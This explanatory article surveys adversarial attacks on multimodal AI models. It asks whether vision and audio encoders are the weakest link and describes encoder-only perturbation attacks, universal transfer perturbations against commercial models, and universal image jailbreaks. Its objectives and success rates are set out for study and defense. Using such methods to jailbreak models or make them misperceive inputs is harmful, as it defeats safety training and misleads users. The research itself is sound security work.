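# Are modality encoders the weakest link in multimodal model security?

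## How multimodal models are assembled and what "weakest link" can mean

A multimodal AI model accepts images, sound or video as well as text, and usually answers in text. Voice assistants, chatbots that read screenshots, and software agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen run on such models. Developers usually build one by connecting a language model, which by itself handles only text, to a network already trained to recognise images or speech. This second network, the modality encoder, turns a picture or recording into vectors (lists of numbers, also called embeddings) that the language model can process alongside the embeddings of words.

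Security researchers have worried about this arrangement since 2023. Image classifiers have long failed on pictures with changes too small for a person to notice, and many modality encoders come from the same line of research. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) attribute the encoders' main vulnerability to this shared origin. They say that an encoder pretrained only on images inherits the weaknesses of such networks and passes misleading vectors to the components that follow it. On that view, the encoder could be the weakest link in the system. Whether it is depends equally on how the parts fit together and on what "weakest link" means.

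### From an uploaded image to an answer

*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes how most multimodal models are built. Developers pretrain an encoder and a language model separately, join them with a small network called the projector (also called an adapter, connector or merger), and then train the combined model further, sometimes adjusting only the projector and sometimes everything. The result is a stitched model. The language model that receives the projector's output and writes the answer is called the language backbone.

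*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model (VLM) with public weights from Alibaba, processes an image. Suppose a user uploads a photograph and asks what it shows. Ordinary software first decodes the file into a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, and resizes the grid so that both sides are multiples of 28. Some services also shrink large images at this point, which opens the way to a separate attack. Suppose the resized photograph is 448 × 448 pixels. The encoder, a 32-layer Vision Transformer, cuts it into a 32 × 32 grid of patches, 1,024 in all, each measuring 14 × 14 pixels. It represents each patch by a vector of 1,280 numbers, and the vectors take up information from one another in every layer. In 28 of the layers, a patch can draw only on patches in its own window of at most 8 × 8 patches,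 while in the other four it can draw on the entire image.

The projector then joins the vectors of each group of four neighbouring patches end to end and passes them through two further layers, which reduce them to a single vector of width 3,584, the same width as the backbone's word embeddings. This turns the 1,024 patch vectors into 256, which the backbone treats much as it treats words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes them as going into the context like the embedding of any other token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write). Position codes mark the row and column each image vector came from. The combined sequence of image and text passes through 28 decoder layers, and the backbone writes its answer one token at a time.

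The backbone never receives the pixels. If two photographs of the same size produced the same 256 vectors, the model would treat them identically, however different they looked to a person. This is the structural reason for suspecting the encoder. But every attack through an image passes through the encoder, even when the encoder works perfectly, so an attack's route is little evidence of which part is at fault.

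Stitched models differ in ways that matter to an attacker. According to *Counting Circuits* (2026), LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, uses a public encoder from the CLIP family, which is trained to match images with captions. Anyone can download that encoder and practise attacks on it. The Qwen Team trained the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL from scratch and later tuned it together with the backbone. For the next model, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers started from public SigLIP-2 weights and continued training. That model also feeds vectors from several encoder layers into several backbone layers, so the two networks no longer connect at a single point.

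Audio models process sound in a similar way. Qwen2-Audio (Chu, Xu and colleagues, *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, 2024) resamples a recording to 16,000 values per second and converts it into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An encoder that began as part of Whisper-large-v3, OpenAI's speech recogniser, processes the spectrogram, and a pooling layer shortens the output so that each vector covers about 40 milliseconds. The backbone, Qwen-7B, therefore receives about 750 vectors for 30 seconds of speech. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) points out that many audio models have relied on Whisper in this way. The developers of the later Qwen3-Omni instead trained a new encoder on roughly 20 million hours of audio. It produces 12.5 vectors per second, according to *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio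 Language Models* (2025).

An early-fusion model trains on text and images in one sequence from the start, rather than joining a separate encoder to a language model later. In the version studied in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025), a single linear layer maps each patch of raw pixels to the width of a text embedding, and one network does all the remaining processing. Other early-fusion designs use a discrete tokenizer, which replaces the image with entries from a fixed codebook. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a current example, a 12-billion-parameter model that takes in squares of 48 × 48 pixels and 40-millisecond slices of raw audio. It uses one matrix of 35 million parameters in place of the 550-million-parameter vision encoder in the larger Gemma 4 models. The larger models' encoders are frozen during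 pretraining.

It is not yet clear whether models with or without a separate encoder will prevail. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage in separate encoders. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, found that models without an encoder do worse on questions about images at equal compute, and they attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier study's training settings. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, also measured a deficit, but they extrapolate that it would close with about a thousandth of the training compute used for a recent flagship model. Both 2026 papers report that most models still build on a pretrained encoder.

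A model without a separate encoder may still do an encoder's job. Harwath and colleagues gave the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 the same 1,000 recordings alongside different texts and pictures. Through the first 12 of 48 layers, the vectors for the sound barely changed with the accompanying material. Processing text, image and sound in isolation through those layers also left accuracy on a question-answering test intact. The early layers therefore behave like an encoder, but Harwath and colleagues ran no attacks, so it remains a guess that they share an encoder's weaknesses. A defender would find them harder to replace than a separate encoder, since text passes through the same weights.

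### How an attack on an image works

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model err. The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much any single pixel value can change. Papers usually give it as a fraction of 255, the maximum pixel value, so a budget of 16/255 allows a value of 100 to become anything from 84 to 116. A white-box attacker has the weights of the model or component under attack. A black-box attacker lacks them, but can compute the perturbation on another model and try it on the target. If it works there, the attack is said to transfer. A universal perturbation works on many different inputs, so the attacker needs to compute it only once.

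Most of these attacks rely on gradients. Because a neural network is a chain of smooth functions, an attacker with the weights can work out for every pixel value whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would push the output in the desired direction, and how strongly. Write x for the image, δ for the perturbation, F for the model, y for the correct output, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from y. The attacker's problem is then:

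maximise L(F(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The usual method, projected gradient descent, moves all the pixel values a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that exceeds the budget, and repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times. An attacker who wants one particular output puts that output in place of y and minimises the loss instead. F can be the whole model or the encoder alone, in which case the loss compares vectors instead of text.

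Text cannot be changed this gradually. A pixel value can go from 100 to 101 and the image hardly changes, but there is no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "car". A small step from a word's embedding lands on a vector that belongs to no word, so the attacker has to try replacing whole words. There are also far more possible images than possible texts. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, calculated the difference for MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM in which an image takes up 32 positions in the context. The number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits, while the number of 32-word texts from a dictionary of 10,000 words has 129.

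### The worry of 2023

Qi and colleagues supported their conclusion that visual input is a "weak link" with an experiment. They optimised one image, under a budget of 16/255, to make MiniGPT-4 likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful requests not used in the optimisation. Compliance rose from 50% to 80% for requests about violence and crime, and from 26% to 62% for requests for attacks on identity groups. A text attack with the same objective had no such budget and used about twelve times as much computation. It reached 59% on identity attacks but only 24% on violence, lower than the rate with a harmless image. MiniGPT-4's safety training was thin, since it complied with half of the requests about violence and crime before the attack. On a more strictly trained version of LLaVA, an image optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 9% to 18%,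 while an image optimised on LLaVA itself raised it to 52%.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found a wider gap. The best existing text attack made Vicuna, a chat model with some safety training, produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of trials. Perturbed images succeeded in every trial against each multimodal model they tested. To check whether the text attacks had failed because the model was robust or because the attacks were poor, they used brute force on the small model GPT-2 to build test cases in which a successful text certainly existed. The better of two attacks found one in only 11% of these cases. They conjectured that stronger text attacks would succeed too, and soon after, Zou and colleagues published optimised text suffixes that jailbroke aligned language models.

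Both 2023 papers computed gradients through the complete model, from pixels to output, so their results apply to the image channel as a whole and do not separate the encoder's contribution from the backbone's. The image channel is also not weaker than text in every current model. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) compared enciphered requests sent as images with the same kind of request sent as text. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the images succeeded 40.9% of the time and the text 10.7%. Against Gemini 3 Flash and the largest Qwen3-VL, text did just as well as images.

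### Two things an attacker may want

Some attackers want the model to misperceive an input. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, altered a picture of a military tank so that a VLM called it an ambulance. Nothing in the model's safety training forbids that answer, which is an incorrect description of the picture.

Other attackers want the model to obey them. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants an answer that safety training should have prevented. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but a third party has hidden instructions in an email, web page or image that the model was only supposed to process. Carlini and colleagues also distinguish malicious users from malicious third parties, and note that third parties may face stricter limits on what the input can look like. Jain and colleagues separate attacks on a model's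 correctness from attacks on its safety training and on control of the model. Of the 65 works in their main table, 20 cover attacks on correctness and 35 cover the other two kinds. Most of the rest cover attacks that corrupt training data. Only 9 of the 65 involve audio, so there is much less evidence about attacks that use sound.

Causing a misperception and making the model obey the attacker require different things of the encoder and the backbone. To cause a misperception, it can be enough to make the encoder's output resemble its output for an ambulance, because the backbone has no other view of the scene. Obedience requires more of the backbone, which has to act on the vectors it receives and, in a jailbreak, go against its training. It may require less of the encoder, because an image can contain an instruction in plain, legible text that the encoder only has to read correctly.

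### Three meanings of "weakest link"

In the title of Zini and colleagues' paper, "weakest link" means the component that an attacker can exploit with the least computation, access or skill. By that measure the encoder is an obvious candidate. It accounts for between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models they attacked, and for 0.9% of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, so computing gradients through it alone takes a fraction of the computation needed for the full model. The relevant evidence is how much computation, access or skill an attack requires and how often it succeeds.

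"Weakest link" can also mean the stage that determines whether an attack succeeds. Suppose a hundred perturbed images all distort the encoder's output to the same degree, and the model does what the attacker wants for ten of them. All hundred attacks entered through the encoder, but the difference between the ten that succeeded and the ninety that failed arises later, in the projector or the backbone. Researchers cannot locate that stage from success rates alone. They have to trace the distortion through the layers, or replace one component while holding the others fixed, to see where successful attacks begin to differ from failed ones.

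In a third sense, the weakest link is the component whose repair would improve security the most. A defender with a limited budget will care most about this sense. Testing for it means hardening one component and measuring how much less often attacks succeed once the attacker knows about the change and adapts. Fixing an easy entry point may help little if attackers can use another. For example, hardening an encoder against perturbations does not stop instructions written as legible text in an image. Repairing a component other than the entry point can also help. A backbone that refuses harmful requests in any form would weaken many jailbreaks through a fragile encoder, although it would still mistake a perturbed image of a tank for an ambulance.

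## Attacks computed on the vision encoder alone

An attacker who only wants a model to misdescribe a picture can compute the perturbation on the vision encoder alone, without knowing the language backbone's weights or the user's question. Researchers often call this a gray-box attack because the attacker knows only one part of the system.

### Two objectives

Zini and colleagues use two versions of the idea. In the targeted version, the attacker picks a second image t and alters the first image x until the encoder E gives similar output for both:

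minimise D(E(x + δ), E(t)) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

D is the mean squared difference between two sets of vectors. The researchers turned their tank into an ambulance this way. The untargeted version has no second image. It pushes the encoder's output away from where it started, under the same limit on δ:

maximise D(E(x + δ), E(x)).

This attack succeeds if it produces any wrong description. It starts from a copy of the image with a little random noise added, because the distance and its gradient are both zero at the original image, leaving the method no direction to follow.

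Neither objective involves any text. The attacker relies on the shift in the vectors to pass through the projector and change the answer. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the shift passes through when the projector is a single linear layer and the smallest singular value of its weight matrix, σ, is above zero. This value is the smallest factor by which the layer can scale any input, so a shift of size Δ in the encoder's output becomes a shift of at least σΔ in the backbone's input.

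That condition is plausible in LLaVA models, whose projector widens each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. It cannot hold in Qwen2.5-VL, whose projector compresses the 5,120 numbers for four patches into 3,584, so some differences must be lost. An attack is unlikely to lose its whole effect this way. But the proof also covers only the backbone's input, and only experiments can show whether the model's answer changes.

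A CLIP encoder produces one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each patch, and VLMs usually take the patch vectors as input. Mei and colleagues calculated that attacking the summary vector has at most about a fifth as much effect on the backbone's input as attacking the patch vectors directly. Their attacks on the patch vectors, with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, cut captioning scores by 94.5% and question-answering scores by 75.7%. The same altered images worked for both tasks, whereas images optimised through the full model for one task did little harm to the other. Some encoder-only attacks are weaker. *PA-Attack* (2026) reports that earlier ones perform poorly across tasks when the budget is small and the steps are few.

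### Results on four open models

Zini and colleagues tested both objectives on four open VLMs of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and gave each a random second photograph as its target, which could show something unrelated. They ran every attack for 50 steps, and each model then described the altered image in one sentence. A small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged a targeted attack successful if that sentence was close in meaning to the description of the target image, and an untargeted attack successful if it differed in meaning from the description of the original.

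| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Targeted success, ε = 0.05 | Targeted success, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted success, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

These budgets are large. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.05 equals 12.75/255, while other studies commonly allow 4/255 or 8/255. An ε of 0.20 lets a pixel value change by a fifth of its range. Zini and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but the example they discuss uses an ε of 0.05.

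The untargeted rates are hard to interpret because the judge compares two sentences without access to the image. Its task is to decide whether they describe "a different main idea, object, or action", but two accurate sentences about a busy photograph can pick out different things. Zini and colleagues do not report how often the judge finds such a difference when the image is unaltered, or when it contains random noise of the same size. Without that baseline, we cannot tell how much of the 93% is due to the attack.

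Such baselines can be large. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA failed on 51.2% of questions about text in unaltered photographs, and on 64.2% after the attack. Describing a photograph is easier than reading text in it, so the baseline for Zini and colleagues' test is probably much lower. The paper also compared four commercial models as judges of whether a description fitted an image, and pairs of them agreed about 90% of the time on average. The gap between 93% and 99.8% in the table is therefore too small to rank the four models.

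Targeted success is harder to produce by accident, so Granite-Vision's 41% is strong evidence that the attack can steer a description. Phi-3.5-Vision's 2% may be due to chance. About 120 of the 1,000 categories in the usual version of ImageNet are dog breeds, so roughly one random pair of images in seventy would show two dogs, which the judge could accept as a match without any attack.

Zini and colleagues conclude that Phi-3.5-Vision is highly robust to targeted attacks. The attacks' success rate did stay flat when the budget quadrupled, but this could mean that 50 steps were too few for this encoder. The attack may also have targeted the wrong vectors, since the researchers had to adapt it to each encoder's internal structure. Untargeted attacks confused Phi-3.5-Vision about as easily as they did Qwen2.5-VL.

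### Is the encoder the weakest component?

The measurements support the paper's title if "weakest" means taking the least time and memory to attack. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds on one high-end GPU, while more than 20 minutes of optimisation through the full model did not succeed. Across the two models measured, encoder-only attacks used 13–16% of the GPU's memory, compared with 44–47% for attacks through the full model.

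It is surprising that the full-model attack failed, though, since Carlini and colleagues succeeded in every trial in 2023 with gradients through complete models. Other measurements also show a smaller saving. Zhang, Bai and colleagues needed 28 seconds per image for a full-model attack and 6 to 10 seconds for encoder-only attacks, and Mei and colleagues report an eightfold reduction.

Zini and colleagues did not attack the projector, the text prompt or the software that resizes images, so they cannot show that the encoder is weaker than any of these. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared the encoder with the projector in *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models*. They computed attacks on each component using the same loss, the mean squared change in the component's output, and the same budget of 8/255. They then measured how well the models answered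 2,000 questions about images.

The outcome depended on the type of projector. LLaVA models use a small multilayer network that converts the patch vectors to the backbone's width. Attacking its output did about as much damage as attacking the encoder's, so this projector added no weakness of its own. InstructBLIP uses a Q-Former, which uses learned queries to extract a small, fixed number of vectors from all the patches. Attacking the Q-Former's output did more damage than attacking the encoder's, even when the attacker lacked the Q-Former's weights and used a substitute taken from a similar model or trained from scratch.

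Zhang, Xie and colleagues attribute the Q-Former's weakness to its architecture. Having fewer vectors does not seem to explain it, since a LLaVA-type projector remained as robust as before when they pooled its output down to a similar number. In models with a Q-Former, then, the encoder is not the most damaging component to attack.

In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) targeted the outputs of a Q-Former. With perturbations limited to 8/255, their attack beat encoder-level attacks on five open VLMs, including two without a Q-Former, but it succeeded less than 17% of the time on GPT-4 and Gemini-2.5.

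### One perturbation for many models

Zini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could prepare images on an open model and use them against any system with the same encoder, but they leave transfer between different models to future work. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) had already run a more demanding test in *X-Transfer Attacks*. They added a single universal perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, to every image shown to models whose encoders they had not used to compute it.

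Their objective resembles the untargeted one above. It reduces the average similarity between an image's vectors before and after the perturbation, across many ImageNet photographs and a pool of public CLIP encoders. The pools contained 16, 32 or 64 encoders, and each step focused on the encoders against which the perturbation was least effective. With the smallest pool, the computation took between two and three GPU-days. The perturbation can be reused with almost no further computation, and Huang and colleagues have published a collection of such perturbations, so a later user needs very little skill.

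They measure success as the share of its normal score that a model loses. If a captioning score falls from 100 to 60, the success rate is 40%. These rates therefore cannot be compared directly with Zini and colleagues' figures, which count images. The table gives the loss for perturbations computed on 1, 16, 32 and 64 encoders.

| Model | Vision encoder | Loss on captioning (MSCOCO) | Loss on question answering (OK-VQA) |
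|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 34.1, 39.6, 47.1, 53.3% | 20.5, 25.0, 30.4, 28.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 9.4, 21.0, 24.2, 29.6% | 17.8, 23.5, 30.2, 31.5% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 18.9, 44.8, 52.9, 64.1% | 22.7, 39.8, 53.2, 53.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 12.3, 23.2, 24.6, 28.6% | 6.2, 14.0, 16.8, 17.6% |

Larger pools of encoders strengthened the attack, up to a point. Captioning got worse in all four models each time the pool grew. In question answering, pools of 32 encoders already did most of the added damage. On VizWiz, a test of questions blind people asked about their photographs, all four models did slightly better against the 64-encoder perturbation than against the 32-encoder one. When Huang and colleagues tested nine CLIP encoders as standalone image classifiers, the average loss rose from 48.4% with one encoder in the pool to 69.2%,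 73.6% and 75.6% as the pool grew.

Pairs of models with the same encoder help test the second meaning of "weakest link", the stage that determines whether an attack succeeds. If the encoder were that stage, both models in a pair should lose about the same share of their performance. But the 64-encoder perturbation cut BLIP-2's captioning score by 64.1% and MiniGPT-4's by only 28.6%. On VizWiz, the losses were 67.3% and 4.0%. Image size could explain part of this gap, because the two models work at different resolutions and the perturbation had to be stretched to fit.

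Huang and colleagues list the same encoder and resolution for OpenFlamingo and LLaVA. OpenFlamingo lost 53.3% on captioning, compared with 29.6% for LLaVA, but it lost slightly less than LLaVA on OK-VQA. Something after the encoder must account for much of this difference, and its effect varies with the task.

The perturbation looks to a person like faint buildings mixed with nonsense lettering. Three of the four models described one altered mountain landscape as the cover of a book. They seem to have processed the perturbation as a second picture laid over the real one.

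Huang and colleagues also computed targeted perturbations for ten sentences they chose. When the target was a great white shark flying over a bridge, LLaVA's output was "A shark is flying over a city". The results were less accurate when the target was a threat to destroy the user's belongings. LLaVA's output described a cityscape with luggage and bags, and BLIP-2's was "I am of destruction". In these examples, objects were reproduced better than statements, as one might expect from encoders trained to match pictures with captions. The researchers suggest that such perturbations could serve as starting points for jailbreaks, but they didn't test any, and image jailbreaks have generally transferred poorly between models.

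### Why transfer often fails

Zhang, Bai and colleagues took a less favourable view of transfer. They computed attacks on one public encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, at 8/255, and tested them on a range of VLMs. A judge model assessed whether each new description could reasonably apply to the original image, so different wording alone did not count as a successful attack. The strongest earlier method, VT-Attack, succeeded on 46.0% of images against LLaVA, which uses that type of encoder. It succeeded on 31.4% against Qwen2.5-VL and 28.2% against Kimi-VL, which have their own encoders.

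They point out that an attack transfers only if two things happen. The perturbation must disturb the target model's encoder, even though the attacker computed it on a different encoder. The disturbance must then persist through the projector and the backbone and change the answer.

Their experiments show that either step can fail. To test the first, they kept LLaVA as the target and computed their own attack on different encoders. The attack succeeded 55.4% of the time with CLIP ViT-L/14, 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder, 34.2% with SigLIP, and 19.6% with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. The second step can fail even when the encoders match. VT-Attack succeeded on 99.8% of images against OpenFlamingo, more than twice its rate against LLaVA, although both models use CLIP ViT-L/14. Huang and colleagues' captioning results differ in the same direction.

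Zhang, Bai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the parts of an image that each network relies on. They ranked image patches by importance for several encoders and for LLaVA, took the top fifth of each ranking, and measured overlap as the number of shared patches divided by the number in either set. The overlap between LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 was 0.112, compared with about 0.111 expected by chance. As far as attention maps can show, then, knowing which patches matter most to the encoder barely helps predict which ones LLaVA will use when it writes its answer. An attack guided by the encoder may put much of its perturbation into background that the backbone ignores.

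A better guide was a map of the patches that CLIP associates with a short caption of the image, which overlapped with LLaVA's by 0.223. Hiding these patches removed more of the important words from a model's description than hiding the same number of random patches. The researchers' method, Grounding-Driven Attack, therefore concentrates the perturbation on them. It raised the success rate from 46.0% to 55.4% on LLaVA, from 31.4% to 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL, and from 31.6% to 41.2% on InternVL3.

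This comparison favours the new method because its budget of 8/255 is an average over the image. Pixels in the chosen regions can change by more than that, while the earlier attacks could change no pixel by more than 8/255. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave every pixel the same limit, their method reached 48.8%, 31.2% and 35.4% on the three models, slightly better than VT-Attack on two of them and no better on Qwen2.5-VL. Their account of why transfer fails may still be right, but much of the measured gain depends on the looser limit.

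Compressing the altered images as JPEG files also weakened the attack, reducing its success rate against LLaVA from 55.4% to 34.2% without any change to the encoder. The attack had not been designed to survive compression, so an attacker who planned for it might do better.

On commercial models, the choice of patches mattered less than the number of encoders and the variety of inputs used to compute the attack. The basic Grounding-Driven Attack succeeded on only 16.6% of images against GPT-4o and 12.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Computing it on three CLIP encoders at once and varying the input images during optimisation raised success to 80.0% on GPT-4o and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. This version reached 81.7% on GPT-5.4, the newest commercial model tested. VT-Attack with the same two additions reached 64.3% on GPT-4o and 63.7% on GPT-5.4.

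Zhang, Bai and colleagues report the two additions only in combination, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The result fits Huang and colleagues' finding that perturbations computed on more encoders transfer better, presumably because they have to exploit weaknesses that the encoders share. Keeping an encoder secret therefore protects a company less against misperception attacks than the failures of single-encoder attacks suggest.

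## Image jailbreaks that did not transfer between models

An attacker with a few public encoders can often make an unfamiliar model misdescribe a photograph, but using an image to make it comply with harmful requests has proved much harder. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and evaluated more than 40 open VLMs. Every model they attacked gave harmful answers, but the same images had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder.

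### One image for many requests

The researchers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single image that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests. They wrote the attack as:

minimise −Σₙ Σ_M log p_M(yₙ | qₙ, x) over x.

Here x is the image, qₙ is a harmful request, yₙ is an answer that complies with it, and p_M is the probability that model M assigns to that answer. The sum runs over all requests and all models under attack. The researchers computed gradients through the complete model, so the image depends on the encoder, the projector and the language backbone.

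The researchers started each 512 × 512 pixel image from random noise or a photograph and optimised it for 50,000 steps. They describe no perturbation budget, so the final image did not have to resemble the original. This gave them far more freedom than a per-pixel limit of 8/255 or 16/255 would have.

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a collection of VLMs that combine various encoders and language models and were trained with the same code. Some pairs of Prismatic models differ in only one component, so comparing them can show whether transfer depends on that component. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 18 more models with newer language backbones.

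The researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, a commercial language model, to rate each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it would help someone with a harmful aim, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100%. An image that only made a model produce nonsense therefore earned no credit. They also tried two specialised classifiers as judges but dropped them because the classifiers often disagreed with the researchers' own judgments.

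The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Each attack succeeded in fewer than 500 optimisation steps, whether or not the language backbone had received safety training. The resulting images also worked on requests that had not been used to optimise them. None of the images transferred to another model, even when the two models shared an encoder or a language model.

Attackers often improve transfer by computing an attack on several models at once, as Huang and colleagues did with pools of CLIP encoders. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Computing an image that jailbroke eight models took about as many steps as computing one that jailbroke a single model.

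The image jailbreaks may have failed to transfer because the attack had too many possible images to choose from. There are far more possible images than short texts, so an optimiser can probably find one that exploits a different peculiarity in each of the eight models without finding a weakness they share. If so, optimising against a few more models would not help much, and attackers would have to restrict the search in some other way.

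An earlier paper by Niu and colleagues reported image jailbreaks that did transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this paper counted any answer that didn't open with a stock refusal as a success, and gave no success rate for unattacked models. They took a request from its main example, for a fake news article about a politician, and sent it to LLaVA with no image. The model wrote almost the same article as in the example.

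### Models with the same encoder and different outcomes

Schaeffer and colleagues turned to nearly identical models to find any transfer. The models all started from the same CLIP encoder, Vicuna language model and randomly initialised projector, and differed in one detail of their later training.

In the first comparison, three target models were trained on the attacked model's data plus one or two more datasets. The image partly transferred to them, raising their harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model.

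In the second comparison, the researchers computed an image on a model after one epoch, a full pass through the training data, and tested it on later versions of the same model. The image became less effective as training continued. After three epochs the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack.

The third comparison covered a common difference in how developers train VLMs. Some first train the projector alone, with the language model frozen, and then train both together, while others skip the first stage. An image computed on a one-stage model had no effect on its two-stage counterpart. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the extra stage in effect gives the projector a different starting point. They conclude that how the encoder's output enters the language model is critical to transfer.

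These training recipes change the projector and the language model but leave the encoder as it was, so a given image produces the same encoder output in every one of these models. Yet that image jailbreaks one model, partly affects several others and does nothing to the two-stage model. This directly tests the second meaning of "weakest link", the stage that determines whether an attack succeeds. For these jailbreaks, that stage comes after the encoder. The experiment does not show whether it is the projector or the language model, because the two were trained together.

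A final experiment used nine of these near-copies. The researchers targeted each in turn with an image computed on the other eight. The images now transferred almost perfectly, except to the two-stage model, where transfer failed again. Few attackers will have eight near-copies of a commercial model. But a company that lightly fine-tunes a public VLM is more exposed, since an attacker can download the same model and make variants of it.

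### A toy model of transfer

The failure was puzzling because other attacks do transfer. Perturbed images that fool one image classifier often fool another, and text jailbreaks computed on open language models have worked on commercial ones. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that attacks that change a model's input (data-space attacks) can transfer, while attacks that change the vectors inside the model (representation-space attacks) generally cannot unless the two models' internal vectors line up.

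They begin with a case simple enough to solve exactly. A network converts an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers, and its output is a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second network computes the same function with rotated vectors. If Q is the rotation, the second network's internal vector is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw. The rotations cancel, so its output is also w · φ(x) for every input.

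If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, both networks output w · φ(x + δ), so the attack transfers exactly.

Now suppose the attacker adds δ to the internal vector instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ. The second network's output changes by (Qᵀw) · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). If the attacker may add a vector of length at most ε, the best choice against the first network points in the same direction as w:

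δ = ε w / ‖w‖.

This changes the first network's output by ε‖w‖ and the second network's by ε w · (Qw) / ‖w‖. Dividing the second change by the first gives the share of the attack that transfers:

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the first network has weights w = (1, 0) and internal vector φ(x) = (3, 1), so it outputs 3. Rotating both vectors a quarter turn clockwise gives a second network with weights (0, −1) and internal vector (1, −3), which also outputs 3. Adding (1, 0) to the internal vector raises the first network's output to 4. In the second network, the same addition gives (2, −3), and the output is still 3 because the added vector is at 90 degrees to the weights and the cosine of that angle is zero.

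If the rotation is random, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction. The cosine then behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in H dimensions. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so the average square is 1/H and the standard deviation is 1/√H. When H is large, the coordinate is close to normally distributed, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The average size of the transferred share is therefore about:

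√(2/(πH)).

Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often use vectors of 4,096 numbers. For H = 4,096, the formula gives about 0.012, so the effect on the second network is on average about 1.2% of the size of the effect on the first, and half the time it is in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance of a larger effect, which puts the chance that even a tenth of the effect transfers, in either direction, below three in a billion.

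### Tests on real networks

Gupta and colleagues tested the hypothesis on three kinds of model because real networks do not differ by a simple rotation. They began with ten image classifiers that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Attacks that perturbed the input images worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the one they were made for, or slightly less well. Attacks that perturbed the vectors at a hidden layer rarely worked on any classifier except the one they were made for. Attacks at the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much at that point.

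For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are series of vectors placed ahead of the word embeddings that need not correspond to any words. They optimised 80 such vectors to make one model comply with harmful requests, then gave them to other models of the same width. In most cases the other models became no more harmful. The attacks were erratic, and the researchers acknowledge as a limitation that some random starts failed even on the model under attack.

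Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model with different amounts and kinds of fine-tuning. Two measures of similarity help explain the difference. Average cosine similarity directly compares two models' vectors for the same text. It exceeded 0.9 for any pair of fine-tuned versions and stayed below 0.05 for independently developed models. CKA compares the pattern of similarities among many texts, and rotating a model's vectors does not change it. Pairs of independent models had CKA scores from about 0.4 to 0.99. A pair with a high CKA and a cosine similarity near zero resembles the toy example, where the vectors have the same arrangement but are rotated.

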